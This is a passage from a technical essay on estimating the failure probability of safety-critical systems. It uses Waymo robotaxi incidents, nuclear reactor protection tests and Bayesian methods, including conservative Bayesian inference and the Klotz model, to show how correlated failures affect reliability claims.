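The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city, combined a shared event with overload. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. City officials cited nearly 1,600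 stops of at least two minutes, as Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, though this figure may count some cars more than once. It also says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

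Each delayed car made the queue longer for the others, so each trip's chance of failure depended on how many other cars needed help at the same time. A pfd per trip does not account for that number. Crowds can have a similar effect. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were part of the gridlock around San Francisco's celebrations, and the mayor asked the state for new rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

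Cars in a fleet that run the same software have the same faults, but this alone does not make their trips dependent. If the software fails on one trip in a million, and each trip is drawn independently from the same mix of trips, the trips are i.i.d. no matter how many cars run it. A shared fault raises the pfd for every car, but it makes their failures cluster only if something exposes many cars to the conditions that trigger it at the same time.

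Waymo's failures to stop for school buses illustrate this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces them to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars stopped for a bus, then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo links the fault to 12 police citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. The cars met different buses on different days, so the failures were more scattered than the entries into construction zones.

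The trips still were not i.i.d., because buses load children only at certain hours on school days and the software changed twice, including a correction that Waymo installed in November. An assessor who pooled all the trips from August to December would therefore mix three versions. The correction did not stop the illegal passes. Education Week (2026) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 and that they continued after the recall.

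A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. So an assessor would also be wrong to blame every illegal pass on one software fault.

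### Whether rarity makes the model good enough

Researchers who apply the Bernoulli model to cars know that trips and miles are not really independent. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the model should still be a tolerable approximation if accidents are rare. They cite a discussion in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which treats each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues admit that this assumption may not hold but call it acceptable in many practical cases. They say they use it because it is simple enough to show how hard the assessment problem is and because it allows comparison with an earlier RAND Corporation study. Neither reason shows that the model is a tolerable approximation whenever accidents are rare.

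Rarity does help in the rain example. Suppose the service runs 5,000 trips a day and the weather lasts all day. After one failure, the expected number of further failures that day is 5,000 × 5.7 in a million, or about 0.03. At least 97% of failures would therefore be the only one that day, and the failure record would look almost exactly like a Bernoulli process.

A closed road gives a different result. Suppose that once in every hundred nights, ten cars meet a closure that is missing from the map, and each has a 30% chance of driving into it. That produces an average of three failures in 500,000 trips, or six in a million. But when a given car drives in, an average of 9 × 0.3, or 2.7, of the others do too.

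| | Rain | Unmapped closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pfd | 1.9 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Further failures expected the same day, after one failure | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| The same, if failures were ten times rarer | 0.003 | 2.7 |

The bottom row assumes that cars become ten times safer in both wet and dry weather, and that unmapped closures appear ten times less often. In the rain example, the failures become even more scattered. In the closure example, they remain just as clustered, even though the average pfd falls to 0.6 in a million, below that of the rain example. The Bernoulli model is tolerable when each failure is accompanied, on average, by far fewer than one further failure, and a low pfd does not guarantee that.

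In Waymo's list of 13 entries into construction zones, each car had on average 4.8 others that made the same kind of mistake on the same day. These entries were only potential accidents, and the argument from rarity works better for actual crashes. A collision usually depends on another road user being in the wrong place for a second or two, and a car that passes ten minutes later will not meet that person. Some crashes cluster, for example on black ice, but Bishop and colleagues give no crash data to show how often.

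### Ways to reduce dependence

One remedy for dependence between demands is to define a longer demand. For a robotaxi fleet, a natural choice is the city-day, meaning all trips in one city on one day. The assessor records whether any car drove into a closure that day, so three cars that did so at Burlingame count as one failure.

Using a longer unit, such as the city-day, leaves much less evidence. After a full year in one city without a failure, the assessor could be 95% confident only that the probability of failure per city-day was below about 0.8%. City-days aren't fully independent either, because a storm may last three days and a long construction project may last months. The probability also rises with the number of cars on the road, so city-days aren't identically distributed while the fleet is growing. An assessor can instead calculate the average failure rate per trip and use the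 variation between city-days to calculate its uncertainty.

Spacing demands out works well for testers, who can choose which runs to include, but is less useful for analysing a fleet's records. An assessor who selected one trip at random from each day would discard almost all of the evidence and probably all of the failures.

Resetting the software removes any dependence between demands that comes from its memory, but the surroundings can still make demands dependent. For example, the same rain can affect a car's trips before and after its computer restarts. Littlewood and Strigini treat a reset as a fresh start only if the inputs after it are independent of the earlier ones.

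An assessor who knows which conditions cause failures to cluster can analyse each as a separate sub-profile. In the rain example, the pfd on wet trips is always ten in a million, so the weather no longer links one failure to another. The assessor then weights the wet and dry figures by their shares of the trips. The evidence about those shares is weaker than the number of trips suggests, because 2,000 wet trips in four storms show only how the cars cope with those four storms, and the next one may be worse. Sub-profiles also do not account for conditions that nobody has identified. Many short runs remain a better safeguard against those than a few long ones.

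For closures, the assessor can treat each closure as one demand and measure how often the fleet encounters one without any car entering it. This matches how the failures arise. But somebody has to log all the closures that the cars handled correctly, and the trip records may not mention them.

### Checking for clusters in the data

An assessor can test for clustering by counting failures in equal periods and comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. The two are about equal if failures are rare and independent, but the variance is larger if failures come in groups, because most periods then have none and a few have many.

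Waymo's recall list covers the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May 2026. It has one, five and seven entries on three of those days and none on the others. The mean is 0.34 entries a day and the variance is 1.91, about 5.6 times the mean. The comparison is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time, so some days offered little chance of failure, and because the recall report mentions other events without listing them. But even if the cars had used freeways on only ten of the 38 days, the variance would be about 5 times the mean.

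Assessors can also check whether failures immediately follow other failures. Salako and Zhao use the Klotz model, in which the probability that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. The assessor needs to know how many runs there were, how many failed, and how many of those failures came immediately after another failure. With ten failures in 100,000 independent runs, the expected number of failures that immediately follow another is about 0.001, so two failures in a row would be strong evidence of dependence.

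This check suits a single machine that handles one demand at a time. A fleet's trips overlap, so the result depends on how the assessor orders them. A service with 5,000 trips a day starts about 70 every 20 minutes. If two cars fail by entering the same closed road 20 minutes apart, about 70 trips elsewhere in the city may separate the failures in a log sorted by time, and even more would in a log sorted by vehicle. The failures look isolated in either log. An assessor has to group trips by place as well as by time, and to try more than one grouping, because a closure affects a single road for a night while a storm affects a city for days.

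Both checks are weak when failures are few, as they usually are for serious accidents. Suppose a fleet has three crashes in a year, all on different days. The variance of the daily crash count is almost equal to its mean, as it would be for independent failures. But even if half of all crashes were followed by another on the same day, there would be a one in eight chance that three crashes in a row came alone. Three isolated crashes therefore rule out only very strong clustering. A record without failures contains no information about clustering.

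Assessors can get more data by examining frequent minor events, such as hard braking. Clustering of these events by day or place is a warning that crashes may cluster too. An absence of clusters is weaker evidence, because minor events may have different causes from crashes. Evidence about how failures arise is therefore as important as statistics. The 13 entries into construction zones would be good grounds for expecting more clusters even without a variance calculation, because the condition that caused them stayed in place while other cars arrived.

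### Which claims about trips can be justified

Estimating an average failure rate doesn't require independent trips. If a fleet has 19 failures in ten million trips, 1.9 in a million is a fair estimate of its pfd however the failures were grouped, provided the trips covered a typical mix of conditions. Dependence affects how confident an assessor can be in that estimate. If the 19 failures came from three events, the assessor has evidence about only three events, so the usual formulas for 19 independent failures give too narrow a range.

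A claim with a confidence level can be justified for crashes with other road users if the software did not change during the period and the claim names the cities and seasons it covers. The assessor should also have checked whether the crashes cluster by day or place. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues would limit such a claim to short periods because manufacturers update the software so often. They are more optimistic about vehicles with narrow tasks in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in an open-pit mine, where the operator avoids changing anything critical. This addresses changes in the pfd, but not events that affect several trucks at once, such as a rockfall that blocks every truck on a haul road. The mine operator can at least list most of these events and record each one.

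Trip counts cannot support the same kind of claim about entering closures, getting stuck in floods or blocking streets. For these failures, the defensible claims are about the fleet, such as the probability that at least one car enters a closure on a given day or that a storm strands cars. These claims rest on far fewer observations than there are trips.

Evidence is scarcest for events that affect a whole city. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed in December 2025 provide plenty of evidence about how a car handles a dark junction, but they all come from one power cut. Waymo said that its confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages. Too few cars had queued for confirmation in those outages to show that the procedure would fail in a larger one.

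## How many demands it takes to support a claim

A system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing a thousand demands without failure, so strong evidence for that pfd takes a longer test. All the numbers below are for a Bernoulli process, for which the required length is easy to calculate.

### The failure-free test

An assessor wants to claim a pfd below p. If the true pfd were p or worse, the probability of n successes in a row would be at most (1 − p)^n. The assessor picks n so that this probability is no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, a system that doesn't deserve the claim then has at most a 1% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

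n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence, this is −4.60517 / −0.0010005, or 4,603 demands after rounding up.

| Claimed pfd | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

For small p, the formula gives about 3/p demands at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Claiming a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many demands, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

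The test is unlikely to pass a system that falls short of the claim, but a system must be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A system with a pfd of 0.0005, half the claimed 0.001, has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure, and one with a pfd of 0.0001 has a 63% chance. For a 95% chance, the pfd must be about 0.000011, roughly 90 times lower than claimed.

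A test plan can allow for an unlucky failure. At most one failure in about 6,640 demands also supports a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence. The assessor has to choose the plan before testing starts, because extending a test after an early failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

The formula also assumes that the test detects every failure. If the checks on the system's output catch a random 90% of failures, the test needs 5,115 demands instead of 4,603. If the checks always miss one kind of failure, no number of demands will reveal it. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) therefore requires perfect failure detection for using the formula.

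Assessors told Ladkin that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" and get a SIL from them. In one scenario, a client wants to use an operating system for a continuous SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. Only 30 million are needed for 95% confidence. But a run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrives in between, so the new application will almost certainly never repeat an input from the logs.

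Past operation may not support a claim about a new application even if the two operational profiles are nearly identical. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's logs usually don't cover that mode. If the new application occasionally produces the same combination, the software will fail there despite its perfect record.

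### Test campaigns on protection systems

IEC 61508 recommends development methods for software but does not require anyone to show that the software meets the failure probability for its SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown this to assessors' satisfaction, some of them at nuclear plants. In Britain, EDF Energy (2024) lists black-box testing, which includes statistical testing, among the independent checks that a plant's owner can choose from, along with others such as code analysis and commissioning tests.

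Testers at Sizewell B ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the primary protection system to support a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*). This was about 400 more than the minimum, but every demand still had to succeed, because a single failure would have cut the confidence to about 96%. At Dungeness B, an older British station, testers ran 395 demands without a failure on a data processing and control system, enough to support a pfd of 0.01 at 98% confidence.

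Because reactor protection software resets after each demand, testers can run demands one after another instead of waiting for them to occur. They can also easily tell whether the system has responded correctly, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown command. If the software fails, its developers correct it and the testers start again from zero.

Testers may not have access to the whole system. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, they had the hardware for only one component. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what tests on separate components can show about the whole system without assuming that the components fail independently. The assessor lists each set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, and adds up the tests on the components in each set. The smallest total replaces n in the formula.

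If a system has two different channels and either can do the job, 2,303 failure-free demands on each support a pfd of 0.001 for the pair at 99% confidence. The pair fails only on demands where both channels fail, and testing either channel could reveal such a demand, so the tests count together, for a total of 4,606. If the system instead fails whenever any one component fails, every component needs about 4,606 demands of its own.

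The most fully described test campaign involved the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor contains experimental loops of piping, and one loop's control system orders a reactor shutdown if a fault in the loop could make power rise. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) tested that system with 10,000 demands in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*.

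They began with the plant's risk model, which lists combinations of component failures that can lead to such an event. They took the 200 leading combinations and drew 10,000 samples in proportion to how often each combination was expected to occur. Thirteen further models varied details such as how long a flow-control valve took to close, which ranged from 15 to 45 seconds. A simulation of the loop turned each sample into a series of pressure, temperature and flow readings. A computer then fed these readings as electrical signals to the real control system and recorded when the system signalled a shutdown. Each test ended with two seconds of normal readings to reset the system.

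A test succeeded if the order came no earlier than the first reading that justified it and no later than half a second after the system should have detected the problem. The system passed 9,939 tests, and the order came late in 45 and early in 16. All the late orders involved one outlet temperature measurement, and all the early ones involved the inlet pressure. The researchers compared the signals that the computer sent with those that the control system received, and found small errors in the hardware that converted them. After they corrected for these errors, no orders were late, and four were early by at most 0.2 seconds. They attributed those four to the hardware as well and recorded no software failures.

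That decision greatly affects their mean estimate of the pfd, which is 0.0001 with no failures and 0.0046 if the 45 late orders count as failures. The researchers' explanation is convincing, because software faults would probably have affected more than one measurement. They also point out that the half-second limit was stricter than the response times in the system's own documents, which were at least 0.78 seconds. But they found the explanation only after seeing the results, and a tester who hopes for no failures has a strong incentive to find such an explanation.

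The system's reliability goal was a pfd of 0.0001. Chu and colleagues call the result consistent with that goal, but 10,000 successes support it at only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take about 20,000 more tests without a failure. The tests also all started at full power and covered only one type of event. The answer mattered little at this reactor, because a separate plant protection system backs up the loop's controls.

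### Updating a belief with test results

Chu and colleagues calculated their estimates by Bayesian updating. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the pfd before the test. They then weight the prior probability of each possible pfd by how likely that pfd makes the observed results, and rescale so that the total is 1. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, describes their beliefs after the test.

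The simplest prior is uniform, so it treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the system fails x times in n demands, the posterior is a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean (x + 1)/(n + 2). With no failures, the confidence that the pfd is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1). This is almost the same as the formula for a failure-free test, and supporting a pfd below 0.001 at 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands instead of 4,603.

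A uniform prior is very pessimistic for safety equipment because it implies an expected pfd of 0.5 before testing and only one chance in a thousand that the pfd is below 0.001. A handbook that Chu and colleagues cite recommends the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, which places more weight near 0 and 1. With that prior, about 3,300 successes are enough for the same claim.

The posterior also gives the chance of future success. After n successes with a uniform prior, the probability of m more successes in a row is

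(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A system that has completed a large number of demands without a failure has an almost exactly even chance of completing the same number again without one. After 10,000 failure-free demands, for example, it has a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure and a 9% chance of completing the next 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini published the equivalent result for hours of operation in 1993. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, describe it as the most favourable case, since it assumes representative testing and no failures.

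Testing can provide enough evidence for reactor protection because testers can easily simulate far more demands than a plant will ever face. If a plant expects 40 demands in its lifetime, 3,959 tests without a failure give a 99% chance that the system will handle all of them.

An aircraft fleet flies far more hours in service than in testing. The fly-by-wire computers of civil aircraft, which carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, have a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years. Reliability targets this far beyond what testing can demonstrate are called ultra-high. Littlewood and Wright doubt that better statistical models would help much, because the difficulty is a shortage of evidence.

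One possible extra source of evidence is the record of earlier products from the same developers. One model treats each product's pfd as a random draw from a family of similar products, and the assessor learns about the family from how its members have performed. In this model, even an excellent record improves confidence in the next product only modestly. An assessor may have millions of hours of data on two or three earlier products but can learn little from so few about how much members of the family differ.

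### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars. With one mile as the demand and p set to the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the failure-free formula requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

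The requirement grows once the cars have fatal crashes, as they eventually will. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, showing that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles, over which they would cause around 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths or injuries before the cars went on sale. Google's driverless fleet, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

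Waymo has since driven most of the RAND distance, although more in commercial service than in tests. By its figures, it had driven 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate because they come from dividing the published differences by the published percentages.

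| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These numbers are large enough to support a claim about injuries. Given random variation in a count of 185, the true reduction in injury crashes could be between about 79% and 84%. The human figure is less certain because it is an estimate of how many crashes people would have had on the same roads. But if that estimate were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, but the upper end of a 95% interval for that count is about nine, still far below the human figure of 58.

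An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026). Austin was the exception, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Austin accounts for only 8% of Waymo's driverless miles, so its results have little effect on the five-city total.

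Deaths are much harder to assess. At the American rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so the 95% reduction does not show how many people died. That category contains about three crashes, and anywhere from zero to three of them could have been fatal. The table gives the confidence, under a uniform prior, that the death rate of Waymo's cars is no higher than the human rate.

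| Deaths in 271 million miles | Confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 34% |

Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would only just support the weakest useful claim, that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they cause 80% fewer deaths, which would match the reduction in injury crashes, would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need more than five years to reach 1.4 billion.

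The human death rate in the comparison may also be too high. The national figure includes deaths on fast rural roads and deaths of motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate. If the rate on the streets where Waymo operates were half the national one, the RAND distance would double to 550 million miles. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform on other roads.

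Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably kill fewer people too. An estimate based only on the number of deaths leaves this out, and using a uniform prior amounts to assuming the opposite.

### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can take such a belief into account without a complete prior. A complete prior needs a probability for every possible pfd, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper on testing driverless cars that the parts of the prior without evidence can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures.

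Suppose an assessor is 75% confident, from the quality of a system's design and the checks on it, that its pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵, and the claim to be supported is the weaker one that its pfd is no more than 10⁻⁴. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's statement, because it doesn't specify how the 75% is distributed up to 10⁻⁵ or how the other 25% is distributed above it. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after a run of demands without failure.

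In that worst case, the whole 75% lies at exactly 10⁻⁵. A long run of successes is less likely at this pfd than at any other in the good range, so the run supports it least.

The worst case puts none of the other 25% of the probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, because a pfd in that range would satisfy the claim. A pfd far above 10⁻⁴ would make the claim false, but a long run of successes would soon rule it out. The worst case therefore puts the whole 25% just above 10⁻⁴. Of all the pfds that make the claim false, these are the most likely to produce a long run of successes.

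Only two possible pfds remain, and Bayes' theorem gives the confidence after n successes:

confidence = 0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)^n]

The better system has a 90.5% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failure, and the worse one has a 36.8% chance. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 75% and 25% gives 0.679 and 0.092, so 10,000 successes support the claim with a confidence of 0.679 / (0.679 + 0.092), or 88%. For 30,000 successes, the chances are 74.1% and 5.0%, and the confidence is 98%. Every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least this much confidence.

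| Successes | CBI, starting from 75% confidence in 10⁻⁵ | Uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 95% |
| 46,050 | 99.5% | 99% |

Reaching 99% takes about 38,850 successes, compared with 46,050 in the ordinary failure-free test. The reduction is modest because the two systems are hard to tell apart in the worst case.

The method cannot support a claim stronger than the starting belief. A million successes would not justify claiming a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁶ here, because all of the 75% probability might lie at 10⁻⁵. To make that claim, an assessor needs a further belief about lower pfds.

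The worst case also depends on which measure the assessor needs. Someone estimating an accident rate needs the expected pfd, not the confidence in a limit. After 30,000 successes, the two-point prior above gives an expected pfd of 1.20 × 10⁻⁵. Moving the 25% prior probability from a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ raises the expected pfd to 1.37 × 10⁻⁵, because the successes are weaker evidence against the lower value. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one measure to calculate another always errs towards optimism.

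### What CBI requires of driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to the RAND question. Their hypothetical manufacturer aims for a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the cars have reached this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim at 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the same claim takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

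The 69 million miles only about double the odds that the cars meet the goal, from 9 to 1 at the starting confidence of 90% to 19 to 1 at 95%.

After a death, the worst case for the good cars shifts from the goal itself to the lowest believable death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because a tyre can burst even on a perfect car. Cars that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death is very strong evidence against the cars being that safe. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The middle row applies Zhao and colleagues' formula to a case they do not report.

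| Claim and record | Uniform prior | CBI, starting from 90% confidence in the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As safe as human drivers, no deaths | 275 million | 69 million |
| As safe as human drivers, one death | 435 million | 1.6 billion |
| 20% safer than human drivers, 43 deaths | 6.4 billion | 79 billion |

Zhao and colleagues defend the large numbers as in the interest of public safety. But the numbers depend heavily on the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, for which there is little evidence. In another of their examples, CBI requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that the cars' fatality rate is about 62% below the human rate, given one death. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² cuts this to 2.2 billion.

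With a record the size of Waymo's, the floor also makes CBI's confidence fall further after a single death than any sensible assessor's would. With 90% starting confidence and 271 million miles without a death, CBI gives 99.4% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. With one death, it gives less than 0.01%, while a uniform prior gives 79%. The CBI figure is a correct lower limit given the stated beliefs, but those beliefs are too vague to be useful once a death has occurred. An assessor could fix this by adding one more belief, for example that the death rate is probably not below 10⁻¹².

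### Whether the prior carries the result

Critics object that Bayesian methods reduce testing only by assuming part of the answer. *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, by Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone, examines a method by other researchers that starts from only 1% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better. The method needs 6,831 failure-free tests to reach 99% confidence, whereas the ordinary formula needs 46,050.

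The method starts with 1% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and spreads the other 99% evenly over every pfd from 10⁻⁴ to 1. This puts nearly all of the 99% on pfds above 10⁻², which a few hundred successful demands are enough to rule out. Very little is on pfds slightly above 10⁻⁴, which take much longer to rule out. The method therefore needs fewer tests than the ordinary formula because of the shape of its prior, not because it is Bayesian. Kristiansen found that more realistic priors greatly increased the number of tests, sometimes beyond what the ordinary formula requires.

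CBI avoids this mistake because it assigns all the doubt to the pfd values that testing is least able to rule out. An assessor who starts with 1% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would need about 102,000 successful demands to claim 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, more than twice as many as the ordinary formula requires.

Conservative Bayesian inference provides no way to check the starting confidence, and the figure of 69 million miles for driverless cars depends almost entirely on starting at 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving the starting confidence from history, by asking how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved to be free of dangerous faults. Nuclear engineers may have something like that record for simple protection systems, but none exists for cars, because showing that even one earlier design had reached 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile would take about 27 billion miles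 without a death.

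## What happens to the claim when outcomes are correlated

Suppose each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a citywide disruption, and each robotaxi trip on a disrupted day has a 50% chance of failing. On all other days, no trip fails. The pfd per trip is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005. A company tests the service with 100 trips a day for 100 days.

The record will be clean (without failures) if none of the 100 days brings an event, which has a probability of 0.999^100, or 90%. If the trips were i.i.d. with the same pfd, the probability would be 0.9995^10,000, or 0.7%. An assessor who applies the i.i.d. formula to the clean record will claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.00046. The company therefore has a 90% chance of being able to make this claim, which is false because the pfd is 0.0005.

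The failure count is still right on average. About one campaign in ten includes an event day and produces around 50 failures, giving an estimated pfd of 0.005, which is ten times too high. But safety-critical software usually has to pass its tests without a failure, so claims come only from campaigns with no failures and always underestimate the pfd.

If each city-day counts as one demand, the same record shows only that fewer than 4.5% of days have a failure, at 99% confidence. It would take 4,603 days without a failure, or more than 12 years, to show at the same confidence that fewer than one day in 1,000 has one.

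### Which way the error goes

Correlated tests make the pfd look lower than it is, as in the example. When outcomes in operation are correlated, assuming independence makes a survival prediction, the chance of getting through some period without a failure, too low. Suppose the pfd is known to be exactly 0.0005 and the assessor wants the chance that all 700 trips next week succeed. Assuming independence, it is 0.9995^700, or 70%. The true chance is 0.999^7, or 99.3%, because the failures arrive about 50 at a time and bad days are rare.

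Littlewood and Strigini warn that the prediction can err in either direction when tests and operation are both correlated. Suppose the assessor uses the uniform-prior formula to predict the next 100 days from the 100 clean test days. With 100 trips a day throughout, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next 10,000 trips all succeed, although the true chance is 90%. Now suppose the testers simulate each day's conditions and run 10,000 trips a day. Their chance of a clean record is still 90%, but the record contains a million trips, and the formula gives a 99% chance that the next 10,000 real trips succeed. The extra trips move the formula's prediction from far too pessimistic to too optimistic, even though they add no new days.

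The direction of the error also depends on what the assessor holds fixed. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, find that assuming independence overestimates the average time between failures when failures cluster. They hold fixed the chance of a failure after a success. If that chance is 0.0001 and runs are independent, one run in 10,000 fails. If each failure instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and about one run in 1,000 fails. An assessor who had measured the overall pfd would have got this average right, because the measurement would have included every failure in each burst.

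### A model with one extra parameter

The simplest model of dependent demands is the Klotz model from 1973, which also provides the earlier check for consecutive failures. It has two parameters: x, which is the pfd, and λ (lambda), the probability that a failure follows a failure. They determine the probability that a failure follows a success. Since a share x of all demands fail, and a share xλ fail straight after another failure, the remaining x(1 − λ) must fail straight after a success. Successes make up 1 − x of demands, so the probability is

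failure after a success = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). If λ is smaller than x, a failure makes failure on the next demand less likely, which might happen if testers deliberately follow each hard demand with an easy one.

A clean record of n demands needs a success on the first demand and no failure after any later success, so

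chance of a clean record = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

The table applies this to a system with a pfd of 0.0001 that faces 46,050 demands, the number needed to support a claim of a pfd below 0.0001 at 99% confidence when demands are i.i.d.

| λ | Average burst of failures | Chance of passing the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 (independent) | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% |
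| 0.99 | 100 | 95% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.99% |

All five systems have the same pfd. When failures come in bursts of ten, the bursts begin a tenth as often as independent failures would, so a test would need about 460,000 demands to be as strict as the i.i.d. test.

When λ is 1, every outcome matches the first, so the chance of passing is 0.9999 however long the test is, as Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The leap-year program can behave like this. If testers run the whole campaign with the clock set to one randomly chosen date, they will see no failures unless that date is 29 February, however many demands they run.

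### Adding doubt about independence

An assessor rarely knows λ, and may think that the demands are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to cover this. The assessor states three prior beliefs:

- θ (theta), the probability that the pfd is no worse than an engineering goal, ε (epsilon)
- φ₁, the probability that outcomes are negatively correlated (λ below x)
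- φ₂, the probability that they are positively correlated (λ above x)

As before, CBI reports the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs, here for the claim that the pfd is below b.

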